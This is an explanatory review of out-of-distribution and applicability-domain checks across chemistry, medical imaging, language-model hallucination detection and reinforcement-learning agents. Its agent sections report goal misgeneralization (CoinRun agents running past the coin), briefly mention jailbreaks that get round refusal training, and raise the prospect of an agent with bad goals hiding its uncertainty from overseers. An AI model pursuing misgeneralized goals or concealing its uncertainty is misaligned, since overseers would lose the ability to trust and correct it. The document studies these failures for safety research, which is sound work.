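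Suppose a new molecule has three close relatives in the training set, with potencies of 5.9, 6.0 and 6.1 on a scale where one unit is a tenfold difference. A model will probably predict about 6.0. If the new molecule lies across a cliff from them, its true value might be 9.0. A nearest-neighbour check would accept the prediction because the relatives are close, and an interval of ±0.8 would miss the true value by 2.2 units. Some checks also measure how much the neighbours' values differ, like the second difficulty estimate that Eklund and colleagues tried. That helps when the training set contains molecules from both sides of the cliff, but here the neighbours' values are nearly the same.

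The frequency of cliffs depends on the target. Dablander and colleagues studied pairs of molecules that share a core and differ at one site, and counted a pair as a cliff if the potencies differed at least a hundredfold. Cliffs made up 8.9% of the pairs for factor Xa and 1.3% for a dopamine receptor. The nine QSAR models they built often missed cliffs when both potencies were unknown, but did much better when given one of the two. Modellers sometimes dismiss cliffs as measurement errors, and some may be, but deleting real ones discards useful information.

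To measure the effect on accuracy, van Tilborg, Alenicheva and Grisoni tested 24 methods on 30 sets of potency data in *Exposing the Limitations of Molecular Machine Learning with Activity Cliffs* (2022). They called a molecule a cliff compound if another molecule was at least 90% similar to it by one of three measures but differed more than tenfold in potency. After finding a software bug, they retrained the models and published new figures in *Correction to “Exposing the Limitations of Molecular Machine Learning with Activity Cliffs”* (2023). Between 9% and 54% of the molecules in each dataset were cliff compounds. The best overall method's typical error was on average only 0.08 units higher on cliff compounds than on the whole test set, though the gap reached 0.32 on one dataset.

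This comparison understates the difference, because the whole test set includes the cliff compounds. If 40% of the molecules are cliff compounds with a typical error of 0.80, and the whole set has a typical error of 0.72, the other molecules must have a typical error of 0.66. Nearly all the cliff compounds had at least one of their near-twins in the training set, so a nearest-neighbour check would have accepted most of them.

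Newer models have the same weakness. *Tabular foundation models for in-context prediction of molecular properties* reports a 2026 test of two pretrained models on the same 30 datasets. The error on cliff compounds differed significantly from the error on other compounds in 28 datasets for one model and 26 for the other, and was usually higher. *When Molecular Similarity Works* (2026) points out that standard benchmarks rarely reveal this difference because they average the error over all test molecules.

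A similar problem can go unnoticed in medical images. Doctors often treat a pneumothorax, which is air that has leaked into the space around a lung, with a chest drain, a tube that is visible on an X-ray. *Improving Medical AI Safety by Addressing Hidden Stratification* (Oakden-Rayner and Dunnmon) describes a pneumothorax detector whose AUROC, a measure of how well it recognises the disease, was more than 15% lower on cases without a drain than on cases with one. Patients without a drain need the diagnosis most. The network had probably learned to detect the drain, much as an agent can learn a goal that matches the intended one only in training.

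X-rays of untreated patients fall within the training distribution, so a check is unlikely to reject them. If an untreated case looks much like a healthy lung, its features will lie among those of healthy lungs, where a feature-based check will find many close neighbours.

Average accuracy can hide such a subgroup. If an aggressive type makes up 5% of cancers, a detector that finds 95% of all cancers might miss every case of it. Oakden-Rayner and Dunnmon found that models tend to do badly on subgroups that are rare, inconsistently labelled or hard to tell from another class. A domain check might flag a rare subgroup if it also looks unusual, but it can't detect bad labels. Oakden-Rayner and Dunnmon recommend that doctors list the subgroups that matter and developers measure accuracy on each one. Grouping test images automatically by their features revealed important subgroups in some tasks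 but not in others.

A model can also become wrong about inputs that it once got right, a problem called concept drift. Suppose a model predicts which molecules kill a bacterium, and the bacterium then evolves resistance to one family of drugs. A molecule from that family that was in the training set still has a distance of zero, so the check accepts it, but the model's prediction is out of date. Checks that look only at inputs cannot detect this change, so finding it requires new measurements.

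### Unfamiliar inputs with right answers

Burning a straight-chain hydrocarbon releases about 650 kilojoules per mole more for each extra carbon atom. A straight line fitted to chains of 3 to 10 carbons therefore still predicts the heat released by a 15-carbon chain well. But the leverage at 15 carbons is 1.85, above the warning value of 0.75, so the check rejects a good prediction.

With images, such rejections discard fewer correct labels the further the model's accuracy has fallen. In the brightness test by Guérin and colleagues, the network labelled 80.4% of images correctly at twice the normal brightness, so a check that rejected all of them would discard about four correct labels for every wrong one it stopped. At four times the normal brightness, accuracy was 37.9%, and the check would discard about 0.6 correct labels for every wrong one.

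Li and colleagues point out that developers deliberately make networks insensitive to changes like these. A convolutional network is built to process an object in much the same way wherever it appears in the frame, and developers often train it on altered copies of the pictures. A check on the network's outputs can detect noise in a scan from another hospital only to the extent that the network is not robust to it, because a perfectly robust network would produce the same outputs for a noisy scan as for a clean one. A check on the raw pixels could still detect the noise, but it would reject scans that the network handles well. Li and colleagues say many users may prefer a robust model to a check that flags mild shifts of this kind.

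### What the scores measure

A network trained to tell planes, cats and trucks apart does not need to learn how cats differ from dogs. Li and colleagues trained one on those three classes from CIFAR-10, and it reached 95% accuracy. Its features for dogs almost entirely overlapped with those for cats, and the Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from the known classes with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance.

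They argue that this is a fault in the whole approach. A feature score measures whether an input's features are far from those of the training data, and an uncertainty score measures whether the network's prediction among the known classes is uncertain. An input can come from a different distribution without either being true.

To estimate how much error is unavoidable, they took four networks trained on ImageNet-1K and trained a linear classifier on their features to separate familiar images from foreign ones. They then tested it on other images from the same collections. Even this "oracle", which had foreign examples to learn from that no developer would have, could not fully separate ImageNet from ImageNet-OOD, a collection of images from new classes. They treat the gap between its AUROC and 1 as error that no check on those features can remove. That claim is a little too strong, because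 a linear classifier can only draw a flat boundary and a curved one might separate more.

Much of the remaining error came from irrelevant features. Using the foreign images to choose the most useful directions in feature space raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 percentage points on average, but a developer without foreign images can't tell which directions to keep.

Uncertainty scores flag some familiar inputs and miss some unfamiliar ones. Many ImageNet pictures show several things, such as a desk with a screen and a keyboard, so low confidence in any one label is appropriate. Although these pictures are familiar, the scores separated them from ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of only about 0.6. The networks were as confident about striped textures, which belong to no known class, as about familiar images, so the scores separated the two no better than chance. Across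 14 networks, the output scores had an average FPR95 of over 60%.

Li and colleagues then tested the usual remedies.

Larger models reduced errors only slowly. With the largest DINOv2 network, the oracle's error on ImageNet-OOD was still more than 5%. The best of six practical scores did worse than the oracle at every model size, because even a larger network has features that are irrelevant to the out-of-distribution images being tested.

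Ensembles measure epistemic uncertainty, which shrinks as training data accumulate. If several people each estimate an average from 100 measurements with a standard deviation of 1, their estimates typically vary by about 0.1, and with 10,000 measurements each, by about 0.01. With unlimited familiar data, the members of an ensemble would all agree even on foreign inputs, so the check would miss them. In an experiment with a Bayesian classifier, which averages over many plausible sets of weights, detection of foreign inputs got worse as the training set grew. This problem is less serious for models that are flexible enough to stay uncertain in regions where they have no data.

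Hybrid scores combine features with logits, but the network computes its logits from its features, so a dog with the features of a cat also gets the logits of a cat. Adding the Mahalanobis distance to the maximum softmax probability helped some networks detect textures but gave no clear advantage on the other two collections. ViM did not consistently beat the simpler scores either.

Outlier exposure improved detection on most of the collections with new classes, though not on handwritten digits, which look very different from the outliers used in training. It also reduced classification accuracy on altered pictures of known classes by more than 10%, probably because the training had lowered the network's confidence on a wide range of unfamiliar images.

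### Judging a check by the errors it catches

The best reply to this critique is that a check can be useful without identifying the distribution. Guérin and colleagues would judge a check by the wrong predictions it stops, and by that standard some of the decisions that look like mistakes are correct.

| What the check does | If the aim is to find foreign inputs | If the aim is to find wrong answers |
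|---|---|---|
| Rejects an ambiguous familiar image that the model mislabels | Mistake | Correct |
| Accepts a brightened cat that the model labels "cat" | Mistake | Correct |
| Accepts a dog that the model labels "cat" | Mistake | Mistake |

An experiment by Li and colleagues shows why it matters whether a check is meant to detect a shift in the data or the model's errors. They took a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. On SNLI, a different collection of sentence pairs, the uncertainty scores had an FPR95 above 95%, no better than chance. But SNLI uses the same three labels, so the model may well be right about many of the pairs. A check that accepts those pairs fails to detect the shift but doesn't miss any errors.

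The reply doesn't help with inputs from new classes, because the model gets all of them wrong. Even a weak check may be worth having, though. Suppose 50 of 1,000 inputs are foreign. With an FPR95 of 60%, the check stops 20 of them and raises about 48 false alarms, and the foreign share of the answered inputs falls from 5% to 3.2%. Some of the false alarms will also be useful because they catch wrong answers on familiar inputs. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier found that scores based on probabilities were the best at finding such errors on images.

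Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on the application, and a developer can use labelled data to measure it. The result holds only for inputs like the labelled ones, so it gives little assurance about kinds of input the developer did not foresee.

### When OOD detection can be learned

The probability that an input is foreign depends partly on how common such inputs are among foreign data, and a training set of familiar inputs contains no information about that. *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2022) defines detection as learnable if some algorithm, given enough familiar data, gets as close as desired to the lowest error its family of rules allows. The algorithm must do this without seeing any foreign examples, and for every combination of familiar and foreign data under consideration.

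When familiar and foreign inputs overlap, an algorithm generally cannot learn the best rule for separating them from the training data. Suppose familiar inputs are half type A and half type B, and foreign inputs are all type B. If 10% of inputs are foreign, then 45% of all inputs are familiar Bs, and the best rule accepts B and is wrong 10% of the time. If 60% are foreign, only 20% are familiar Bs, and the best rule rejects B and is wrong 20% of the time. The training data contain only familiar inputs, so they look the same in both cases and can't show which rule to use.

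Detection can be impossible to learn even when familiar and foreign inputs never overlap. Suppose the training inputs are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and so on up to 1. Without further assumptions, they are consistent both with familiar data that cover everything in between and with foreign inputs at 0.15. Fang and colleagues proved that detection is not learnable in this situation for many common families of rules. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) shows that it remains impossible with any family of rules, even if the amount of data needed is allowed to differ from case to case.

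Fang and colleagues found that fully connected neural networks can learn to detect foreign inputs that do not overlap with familiar ones only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but there are too many possible images for this to help much. A colour photograph of 32 × 32 pixels has 3,072 values with 256 levels each, which gives about 10^7,398 possible images. If any image missing from the training set might be foreign, the detector would have to be trained on nearly all the images it should accept.

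Detection becomes learnable when all inputs lie within a bounded region and every foreign input is more than a distance τ from every possible familiar one. With enough training data, nearly every familiar input has a training input within τ and no foreign input does, so a nearest-neighbour check with its threshold at τ works.

Covering all the familiar inputs can take a very large number of training inputs. When τ is 0.1, five well-placed training inputs can cover a line of length 1, but covering a ten-dimensional cube with sides of length 1 takes at least 3.9 billion. Real data usually occupy a small part of the space, which is one reason checks work better in practice than this figure suggests.

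Garov and Chaudhuri showed that detecting foreign inputs is learnable even without a gap between them and the familiar ones, if the familiar inputs fill a convex region, have a probability density there and never overlap with the foreign ones. Their method accepts only inputs that must be familiar under these assumptions, which amounts to the convex hull check. But no fixed number of training inputs is enough for every such distribution, so a developer can't know in advance how many to collect.

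These results concern worst cases, and real data may be easier to handle. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors succeed on benchmarks because the data there have convenient properties, such as a gap between familiar and foreign inputs. Foreign inputs that closely resemble familiar ones are more likely to overlap with them, and Fang and colleagues leave open when a detector can learn to find such inputs. They conclude that no single algorithm will work in every setting.

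### Tuning on the wrong outliers

*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) proves impossibility results for learning a good ranking, as measured by AUROC, that are similar to those for learning a good accept-or-reject rule. The share of foreign inputs doesn't affect AUROC, but the best ranking still depends on where those inputs lie.

In a one-dimensional example from Li and colleagues, familiar inputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and foreign inputs follow one with mean 2 and the same standard deviation. A check based on the exact familiar distribution treats inputs far from 0 in either direction as unusual, while a check tuned on the foreign inputs flags only high values. The table adds a second kind of foreign input, with mean −2, that the tuned check was not tuned on.

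| Check | AUROC, foreign mean 2 | AUROC, foreign mean −2 |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from 0 | 0.855 | 0.855 |
| High values only | 0.921 | 0.079 |

Tuning improves detection of the expected outliers but makes the check far worse than chance on the others. The first column also shows that a model can describe the familiar data perfectly without being the best detector. Li and colleagues found the same with ImageNet features, where detection improved steadily as they made their density model fit the familiar images less well.

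Foreign images can differ from familiar ones in many ways, so a check tuned to detect one kind of difference can miss others. For one transformer, computing the Mahalanobis distance using the 32 directions that best revealed ImageNet-OOD images made it worse at detecting textures and iNaturalist's pictures of plants and animals. In another experiment, Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with a third class for everything else, represented by cups and skyscrapers. The network correctly put bottles and cans in the third class, but it often failed to do so with hamsters and mice, which look more like porcupines than like cups.

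Like outlier exposure, an extra class for foreign inputs works best when the developer can predict those inputs. This is difficult for a self-driving car, which may meet something different each time. Deliberately crafted inputs are harder still, because an attacker can look for whatever the check misses. Good results on naturally occurring outliers are therefore weak evidence that a check will catch crafted ones.

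## Language models and agents

The checks described so far need either the training data or a fixed set of training classes, and the user of a large language model usually has neither. The model first learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) from a body of text, and its developers then train it further to follow instructions. Plaut points out in *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* that the text used in the first stage is massive and usually unpublished. The data for the second stage may be easier to handle, but a request unlike anything in that data can still resemble text from the first stage.

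### What "in distribution" means for a language model

Access to the training text wouldn't solve the problem, because almost any prompt resembles some of it. Suppose a user asks a model to delete the duplicate orders from a shop's database. The training text probably contains many such requests and the commands to carry them out. But this shop may record a customer's second purchase of the same item in a way that looks like a duplicate. A check on the wording would accept the request even though the task is unfamiliar.

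*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length theory of deep learning, counts the goals, the form of the interaction and the scoring rule as part of a language model's distribution. A model can look robust because a benchmark resembles its training text, and then fail when any of those other factors changes.

Researchers often define "outside" relative to their own experiment. In one task from *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (2025), the ordinary prompts quote 10 to 64 words of a novel and the "out-of-distribution" prompts quote 128. The model has probably read many passages of both lengths. *OODBench* (2026), a benchmark for models that handle images and text, tries to measure novelty directly by calculating how much its images overlap with the training data of open models. It estimates an overlap of at most 5% for at least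 90% of those models. Developers of closed models don't publish the training data required for this calculation.

*Broadening the training set for alignment* argues that dividing inputs into those inside and those outside the training distribution is too coarse. Suppose a network has learned to recognise forks with three and five tines. A four-tined fork is new but falls between the training examples. A six-tined fork falls outside their range in one respect, and a two-tined wooden fork seen from below through a glass table does so in several. All three are technically outside the training distribution, but the network is much more likely to recognise the four-tined fork correctly.

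### Measuring familiarity from inside the model

Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, avoided the problem by building a model whose training data they knew. They trained a small language model from scratch on simple stories with no typing errors, so that text with errors would be new to it. They then trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that describes the model's internal activations as a combination of a few features from a list of 4,096. Their score for an activation x is

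F(x) = ‖x − x̂‖²/s + Σ_i z_i log((1 − p_i)/p_i).

Here x̂ is the autoencoder's reconstruction of x, s is the median reconstruction error in training, z_i is the strength of feature i, and p_i is how often that feature was active in training. The first term is high when the autoencoder can't reproduce the activation, and the second is high when rare features are active. At a strength of 1, a feature that was active 1% of the time in training adds 4.6 to the score, while one that was active half the time adds nothing. When every word in the text contained an error, nearly 30% more features were active than on clean text.

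They also put typing errors into the questions of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. With errors in 5% of the words, the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, fell from 66.7% to 51.0%, and the number of active features rose. GPT-5-thinking-nano's accuracy fell from 91.3% to 86.5%, although its reasoning usually suggested it had detected the errors. GPT-4o mini's accuracy fell by 7.3 percentage points when 5% of the words had errors, but by only another 6.1 when 75% did. Something else about the altered prompts may have contributed, since this pattern would be odd if the errors alone were responsible.

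This score measures how familiar the input is, and a program can compute it before the model starts to answer. But it requires the model's activations, which OpenAI doesn't release. Llama's training text also almost certainly contains typing errors, so a high score on text with such errors may mean the input is rare rather than new.

### Token probabilities

Most other methods estimate whether the answer is wrong, rather than whether the question is familiar. Researchers call this hallucination detection, where a hallucination is a fluent answer that is false or unsupported. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compares 16 detectors on 17 datasets ranging from trivia to computer code. It grades detectors by whether they separate true answers from false ones, so a detector should accept a correct answer even if the question is unlike anything in the training text.

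The simplest signal is the probability the model gives to its own words. On a multiple-choice question, this is the maximum softmax probability over the answer letters. Plaut and two colleagues tested it in 2025 on 15 models and five datasets. They checked whether the probabilities were calibrated, meaning, for example, that 80% of answers with a probability of 0.8 are right, and whether right answers at least tended to get higher probabilities than wrong ones.

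Models trained only to predict text were well calibrated, but models trained further for conversation were not, regardless of capability. In both groups, the probability a model assigned to its answer still helped to predict whether the answer was right, especially in more capable models. A chat model's probability of 0.9 therefore doesn't reliably mean a 90% chance of being right, but users can find a threshold that works by testing the model on labelled questions.

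Longer answers are harder to score. Perplexity, a common measure, is one divided by the geometric mean of the token probabilities. Four tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.5 have a perplexity of 1.33. The 0.5 might reflect doubt about a fact, or only a choice of wording, such as "film" or "movie". If a closed model's probabilities aren't available, the user can score the text with an open model. *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that this measures the open model's uncertainty, not the closed model's.

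### Agreement among sampled answers

Semantic entropy measures disagreement about meaning and ignores differences in wording. *HalluScan* (2026), another benchmark, computes it as follows.

1. Ask the model the same question K times, with some randomness in its choice of words.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if a separate language model judges that each follows from the other.
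3. Compute the share p_k of the answers that fall in each group.
4. Compute H = −Σ p_k log p_k, and divide by log K to get a score between 0 and 1.

Suppose a user asks ten times when a bridge opened. Six answers give 1932 in various wordings, three give 1934 and one gives 1930. The entropy is 0.90 and the score is 0.39. If all ten answers gave 1934, the score would be 0, whether or not that was the right year.

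The method therefore tests only indirectly, through consistency, whether an answer is likely to be correct. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) describes its target as confabulations, which are both wrong and arbitrary. A mistake that the model makes every time, perhaps because its training text repeats it, gets the same score as a fact. Ensembles have the same weakness when all their members extrapolate in the same way.

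*From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) adds the token probabilities of the sampled answers, because answers that agree in meaning may still contain improbable tokens. Errors remain hard to catch when the wrong answers agree in meaning and their tokens have high probability.

### Trained classifiers, stated confidence and abstention

A developer with access to the model's activations can use them to train a simple classifier, often called a probe. The developer runs the model on questions with known answers, saves its activations from one layer and labels each of its answers right or wrong. The probe then learns to predict the label from the activations. It estimates whether an answer is likely to be correct, but it has its own applicability domain, so a probe trained on trivia questions may not work on code. *OpenHalDet* found that access to a model's internals raised the best achievable performance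 but did not guarantee a reliable improvement, and that the results depended on the task and the model.

Asking the model how confident it is requires only one answer and no access to its internals. The stated figure is an estimate of correctness, so it is useful only if it tracks how often the model is right. *OpenHalDet* singles out this signal, among all those it covers, as varying strongly from one setting to another.

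The model can also learn to abstain. One way is to give it questions with known answers, find those it usually gets wrong, and fine-tune it to answer "I don't know" to them. The developer's choice of examples determines whether the model learns to recognise unfamiliar inputs or likely errors. Here it learns to recognise likely errors, and it may decline only questions that resemble the training examples. Grading that rewards guessing can also undo the training.

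Training models to refuse harmful requests shows how learned abstention can fail. Plaut points out that this training protects people only if it generalises to jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round it. Suresh and colleagues report that their autoencoder flagged successful jailbreaks as unusual, so a familiarity score might catch some requests that the model should have refused.

### Agents that pursue the wrong goal

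An agent takes many actions in a row, and each one affects what it encounters next. In a situation that looks familiar, it can act with its usual skill but pursue the wrong goal, because its training did not distinguish that goal from the intended one.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) demonstrated this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* using CoinRun, a video game in which the agent runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. The agent's only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the experimenters moved it elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end. It still avoided the obstacles, so it had kept its skills but pursued a different goal.

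To find out what that goal was, the researchers let the agent pass through the end wall. It kept moving right in all 114 cases, so "go right" describes its behaviour better than "go to the wall". Another agent, which had learned to reach a yellow line in a maze, chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. In a third game, agents earned points only for opening chests and trained in mazes where keys were scarce. When later mazes had twice as many keys as chests, the agents collected all the keys before opening the last chest, although they needed only half of the keys.

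In an example from DeepMind (2022), an agent learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert. When the researchers replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed that partner, even though it could observe that it was losing points.

More varied training can help. When the coin was in a random place in 2% of the training levels, the CoinRun agent became much more likely to collect it. But the developer has to know which feature to vary. Plaut gives the example of a robot that learned to make coffee on an uncluttered worktop and now finds a vase there. Its training is equally consistent with breaking the vase being good, bad or neutral. The robot can't work out which is true from its skill at making coffee, however great, so it needs information from somebody else.

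### When an agent should ask for help

In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024), Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues tested whether the CoinRun agent could tell when it needed help. They trained one agent with the coin always at the end of the level and a second, the expert, with the coin in random places. The first agent then played 1,000 levels in which the coin had been moved. Whenever a signal crossed its threshold, the expert chose the next action.

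Five of the signals, including the largest probability and the entropy, came from the agent's action probabilities. Two others came from Deep SVDD, an OOD detector that trains a network to map familiar inputs close to a central point and scores new inputs by their distance from it. One used the raw image as input, and the other used the agent's internal features.

The agent did better with every signal than it did without help. But asking for help equally often at random moments beat all five signals based on action probabilities and did about as well as Deep SVDD. With the action signals, the agent mostly asked after it had reached the far wall, and rarely when it passed the coin. Random requests were spread over the whole level, so some came early enough for the expert to steer the agent to the coin.

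To see how much better a signal could be, they trained two more systems to decide when the expert should take over, using levels with moved coins. A developer couldn't do this in practice without having the test conditions in advance.

| Input to the system | Requests when the coin was visible | Requests when it was not |
|---|---|---|
| Raw image | 11.4% | 0% |
| The agent's internal features | 6.1% | 13.4% |

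Both systems did far better than the practical signals. The one that used the raw image had learned to ask for help when the coin appeared. The other asked near ledges, where coins often lay, and seemed to ignore the coin itself. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the agent's features don't represent the coin at all, because the agent never needed to see it to earn points. This may be slightly overstated, since the agent in the original experiment collected moved coins a little more often than one that couldn't see them would have. But if the features carry almost no information about the coin, a check on those features can't reliably detect that it has moved.

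An unpublished follow-up by Czempin and colleagues (2026), which Plaut summarises, changed the rules so that the expert, once asked for help, keeps control for the rest of the level. The two best methods were asking when the agent's largest action probability is low and asking with a fixed probability at every step. Deep SVDD and an ensemble did no better than choosing at random, at the start of each level, whether to give the expert control.

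Asking for help with a fixed probability at each step works because a level that runs long has probably gone wrong. If the agent has a 1% chance of asking at each step, the probability that it has asked is 63% by step 100 and 99% by step 500. Plaut points out that this is good enough only because running to the wall does no harm in CoinRun. If the wrong goal were dangerous, the request could come too late.

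The results are similar in other games. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) compared 23 methods in 19 environments, including mazes, video games and simulated robot arms. It deducted a penalty for every step on which the expert acted, and averaged the results over different penalties. No method was best in more than three environments, and asking the expert at random was again among the strongest. Scores from the agent's outputs did significantly better than Deep SVDD in 10 of the 19 environments.

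Developers can also set the threshold without an expert. They train a weaker copy of the agent on fewer levels and have the full agent act as its expert on the training tasks. They then find the threshold that works best for this pair and use it for the full agent and the real expert. Choosing the threshold under the true test conditions instead usually improved results only slightly, so the signals seem to be the main limitation.

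### Plaut's agenda

Plaut proposes that developers accept unfamiliar situations as inevitable, train agents to detect them, and have the agents act cautiously when they do. Caution can mean asking for help, doing nothing or switching to a safe fallback. He argues that three alternatives are incomplete because training can't cover every situation, some situations are ambiguous whatever the agent has learned, and people can't watch every action of every agent.

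The theoretical part of the agenda begins with an agent that must choose between two actions without knowing which leads to high reward forever and which to none. An agent that learns only by trying may lose all future reward on its first step. Plaut and his colleagues proved that an agent that can ask a mentor for help can avoid this if what it learns in one situation carries over to similar ones. Over time, its average reward approaches the mentor's and the share of steps on which it asks falls towards zero. If the number of requests grew with the square root of the number of steps, for example, the agent might ask 100 times in 10,000 steps (1%) and 1,000 times in a million (0.1%). The proof assumes that the agent can measure exactly how similar two situations are, which none of the detectors in the coin experiments came close to doing.

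A second proof, by Liaw and Plaut (2026), replaces the mentor with a safe fallback that earns no reward. The agent tries its learned behaviour only in situations close enough to its training, and over time learns where that behaviour works. The proof assumes that the reward changes gradually as situations become less familiar. This assumption would fail where a small difference is disastrous, much as activity cliffs cause nearest-neighbour checks to fail in chemistry.

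Bonagiri and colleagues (2025) tried telling language-model agents that they could quit. They ran 12 models on 144 tasks with simulated tools, and another language model graded safety and helpfulness from 0 to 3. A short notice that quitting was allowed raised the average safety score by 0.17. Instructions to quit whenever the agent couldn't rule out negative consequences, or needed more information to act safely, raised it by 0.40 and lowered helpfulness by only 0.03. The agents were prompted to quit, not trained to. The experiment also didn't test a prompt that urged safety without mentioning quitting, so the option to quit may not explain the whole gain.

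One objection is that an agent with bad goals would hide its uncertainty. Plaut agrees that it probably would, but says his approach is meant for training, where it should make the agent uncertain about its goal and give it a reason to ask. It is not meant to catch an agent that already wants to deceive.

Long tasks are a more immediate problem. If a task takes 200 steps, all familiar, and the check raises false alarms on 5% of familiar steps, the agent will stop about ten times. If the alarms are independent, only about one such task in 28,000 will run without interruption. Raising that to nine tasks in ten would require a false-alarm rate of about 0.05% per step, and a threshold that lenient would miss many of the steps that matter. Real tasks also contain many steps that are unfamiliar but harmless. An agent repairing a large program may see a new file or error message at almost every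 step, so even a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would keep stopping it.

Plaut concedes that requests may become unmanageable when each supervisor has many agents. He argues that nobody should deploy agents in high-stakes work without at least partial supervision, but expects that there will be commercial pressure to do so. Running the check only before irreversible actions, such as deleting data or sending money, would reduce the interruptions. If each 200-step task had four such actions, 81% of tasks would finish without a false alarm at the original rate of 5% per check. The agent or its designer would have to recognise those actions in advance, which is easy for a bank transfer but harder when the mistake is running past a coin.

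## What the check costs

Besides causing interruptions like the ten in that 200-step task, a domain check uses computing time and memory, and someone has to build and maintain it. Each rejection also deprives the user of an answer that may have been right.

### Computing time and memory

Chemists rarely need to worry about how much computing the check takes. A fingerprint with 2,048 yes-or-no entries takes up 256 bytes, so the fingerprints of 20,000 training molecules fit into about 5 megabytes, and a laptop can compare a new molecule with all of them almost instantly. The check takes more computing for image networks, because they may have to process many pictures a second and may have been trained on more than a million.

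The extra computation a check needs can be compared with a forward pass, the computation that turns an input into logits, which the network has to do anyway to make its prediction. In ResNet-50, a widely used image network, a forward pass takes about 8 billion arithmetic operations. The maximum softmax probability, the maximum logit and the energy each apply only a short formula to the logits, so they add almost no computation. *Tracking the Discriminative Axis* (2026) gives the extra arithmetic and storage for several scores on this network, with ImageNet-1K as the training set.

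| Score | Extra arithmetic, as a share of one forward pass | Stored data |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | Under 0.0001% | None |
| ViM | 0.06% | 8.6 MB |
| Nearest neighbours | 64% | 10.5 GB |
| Mahalanobis distance (a recent variant) | 113% | 25 MB |
| ODIN | 300% | Almost none |

ODIN takes a lot of compute because it needs a backward pass to choose how to alter the pixels, then another forward pass on the altered image. The backward pass alone takes about as much compute as two forward passes. The nearest-neighbour check compares each new image with all 1.28 million training images. Storing 2,048 features for each training image, at 4 bytes per feature, takes 10.5 gigabytes.

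Most of the 113% extra arithmetic for the Mahalanobis distance looks avoidable, because it comes from repeating a large matrix multiplication for each of the 1,000 classes. A program could transform the features once and then measure ordinary distances to the class means, which would cut the extra arithmetic to about 0.2%.

The computing time for curvature-based scores also depends on which curvature the programmer computes. Measuring how the output curves as all of the network's weights change takes many extra passes through the network. A formula gives the curvature with respect to the features from the probabilities and the final layer's weights, so computing it adds little time to a forward pass.

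The amount of arithmetic a check needs is only a rough guide to its running time. In *Timing Performance Benchmarking of Out-of-Distribution Detection Algorithms* (2023), Luan, Gu and colleagues timed 13 detectors on a workstation and on a Jetson Nano, a small computer for devices such as robots, with 2 gigabytes of memory. The table gives their times in milliseconds per image, including the forward pass, for a small network trained on CIFAR-10.

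| Score | Nano, main processor | Nano, graphics processor | Workstation, graphics processor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network alone | about 53 | 5.9 | 0.14 |
| GradNorm (size of the gradients) | 52 | 8.7 | 0.69 |
| Nearest neighbours | 65 | 13.4 | 1.04 |
| ODIN | 307 | 25.1 | 0.54 |
| Mahalanobis, three layers | 473 | 45.9 | 1.21 |
| Gram (correlations between features) | Out of memory | Out of memory | 1.65 |

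A camera that takes 30 pictures a second leaves 33 milliseconds to process each one. On the Nano's graphics processor, ODIN would just meet that limit, but this version of the Mahalanobis distance would not. With a real camera, both would take longer, because the measured times are averages over batches of 32 images and a device usually needs more time per image when it handles them one at a time.

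The ranking also depends on the hardware. The nearest-neighbour check took about half as long as ODIN on the Nano's graphics processor and twice as long on the workstation's. This is because a graphics processor speeds up passes through the network far more than it speeds up the search for neighbours. Luan and colleagues found that slower detectors were not consistently more accurate. They considered the maximum softmax probability, the maximum logit, the energy, ViM and ReAct safe choices for most applications.

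The differences persist on newer hardware. *TriScore* reports total times for a CIFAR-10 benchmark on an H100, a data-centre graphics processor: 19 seconds for the maximum logit, 26 for the maximum softmax probability, 39 for ODIN, 46 for ViM and 380 for nearest neighbours. These times partly reflect the quality of the code. GEN, another score that needs only one forward pass, took 85 seconds because its code does slow extra work on each batch.

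The nearest-neighbour search takes much less computation if developers store fewer training examples. *Zero-Shot Test-Time Canonicalization using Out-of-Distribution Scoring* (2026) found that one such check, using a subset of ImageNet, had an overhead of less than 5% compared with the energy score. The overhead was generally largest with small networks, whose forward pass is quick.

An ensemble of five networks takes about five times the computation of one, both in training and for every prediction. Running the five in parallel avoids the extra delay but requires five times the hardware. Dropout sampling with 50 runs can take up to 50 times the computation of a single prediction, although a program can reuse the output of the layers before the first dropout step. For language models, computing semantic entropy from ten samples requires generating ten answers instead of one. Measuring disagreement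 among the trees in a random forest adds almost no computation, because the forest has to run all its trees anyway.

A check can also save computing time. *AP-OOD* (2026) describes a detector that checks a text after a summarising model has read it but before the model generates a summary. Reading took about 10% of the model's running time, and the detector took less than a fifth of the combined time for reading and checking. If the model needs 100 milliseconds per text, the check therefore adds at most 2.5 milliseconds, and each rejected text saves 90. Rejecting about 3% of texts would save enough time to offset the check, unless the rejected texts then go to a system that needs more computing time.

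### Data and engineering

Most distance checks can store summaries instead of the training data. Leverage with 25 descriptors needs only a 26 × 26 matrix, and the Mahalanobis distance and ViM can also use summaries. But computing the summaries requires the training data, and people who download a trained network often get only its weights. *TriScore* needs no training data. It calibrates its scores on up to 5,000 familiar images that the network did not train on, which a user may be able to supply.

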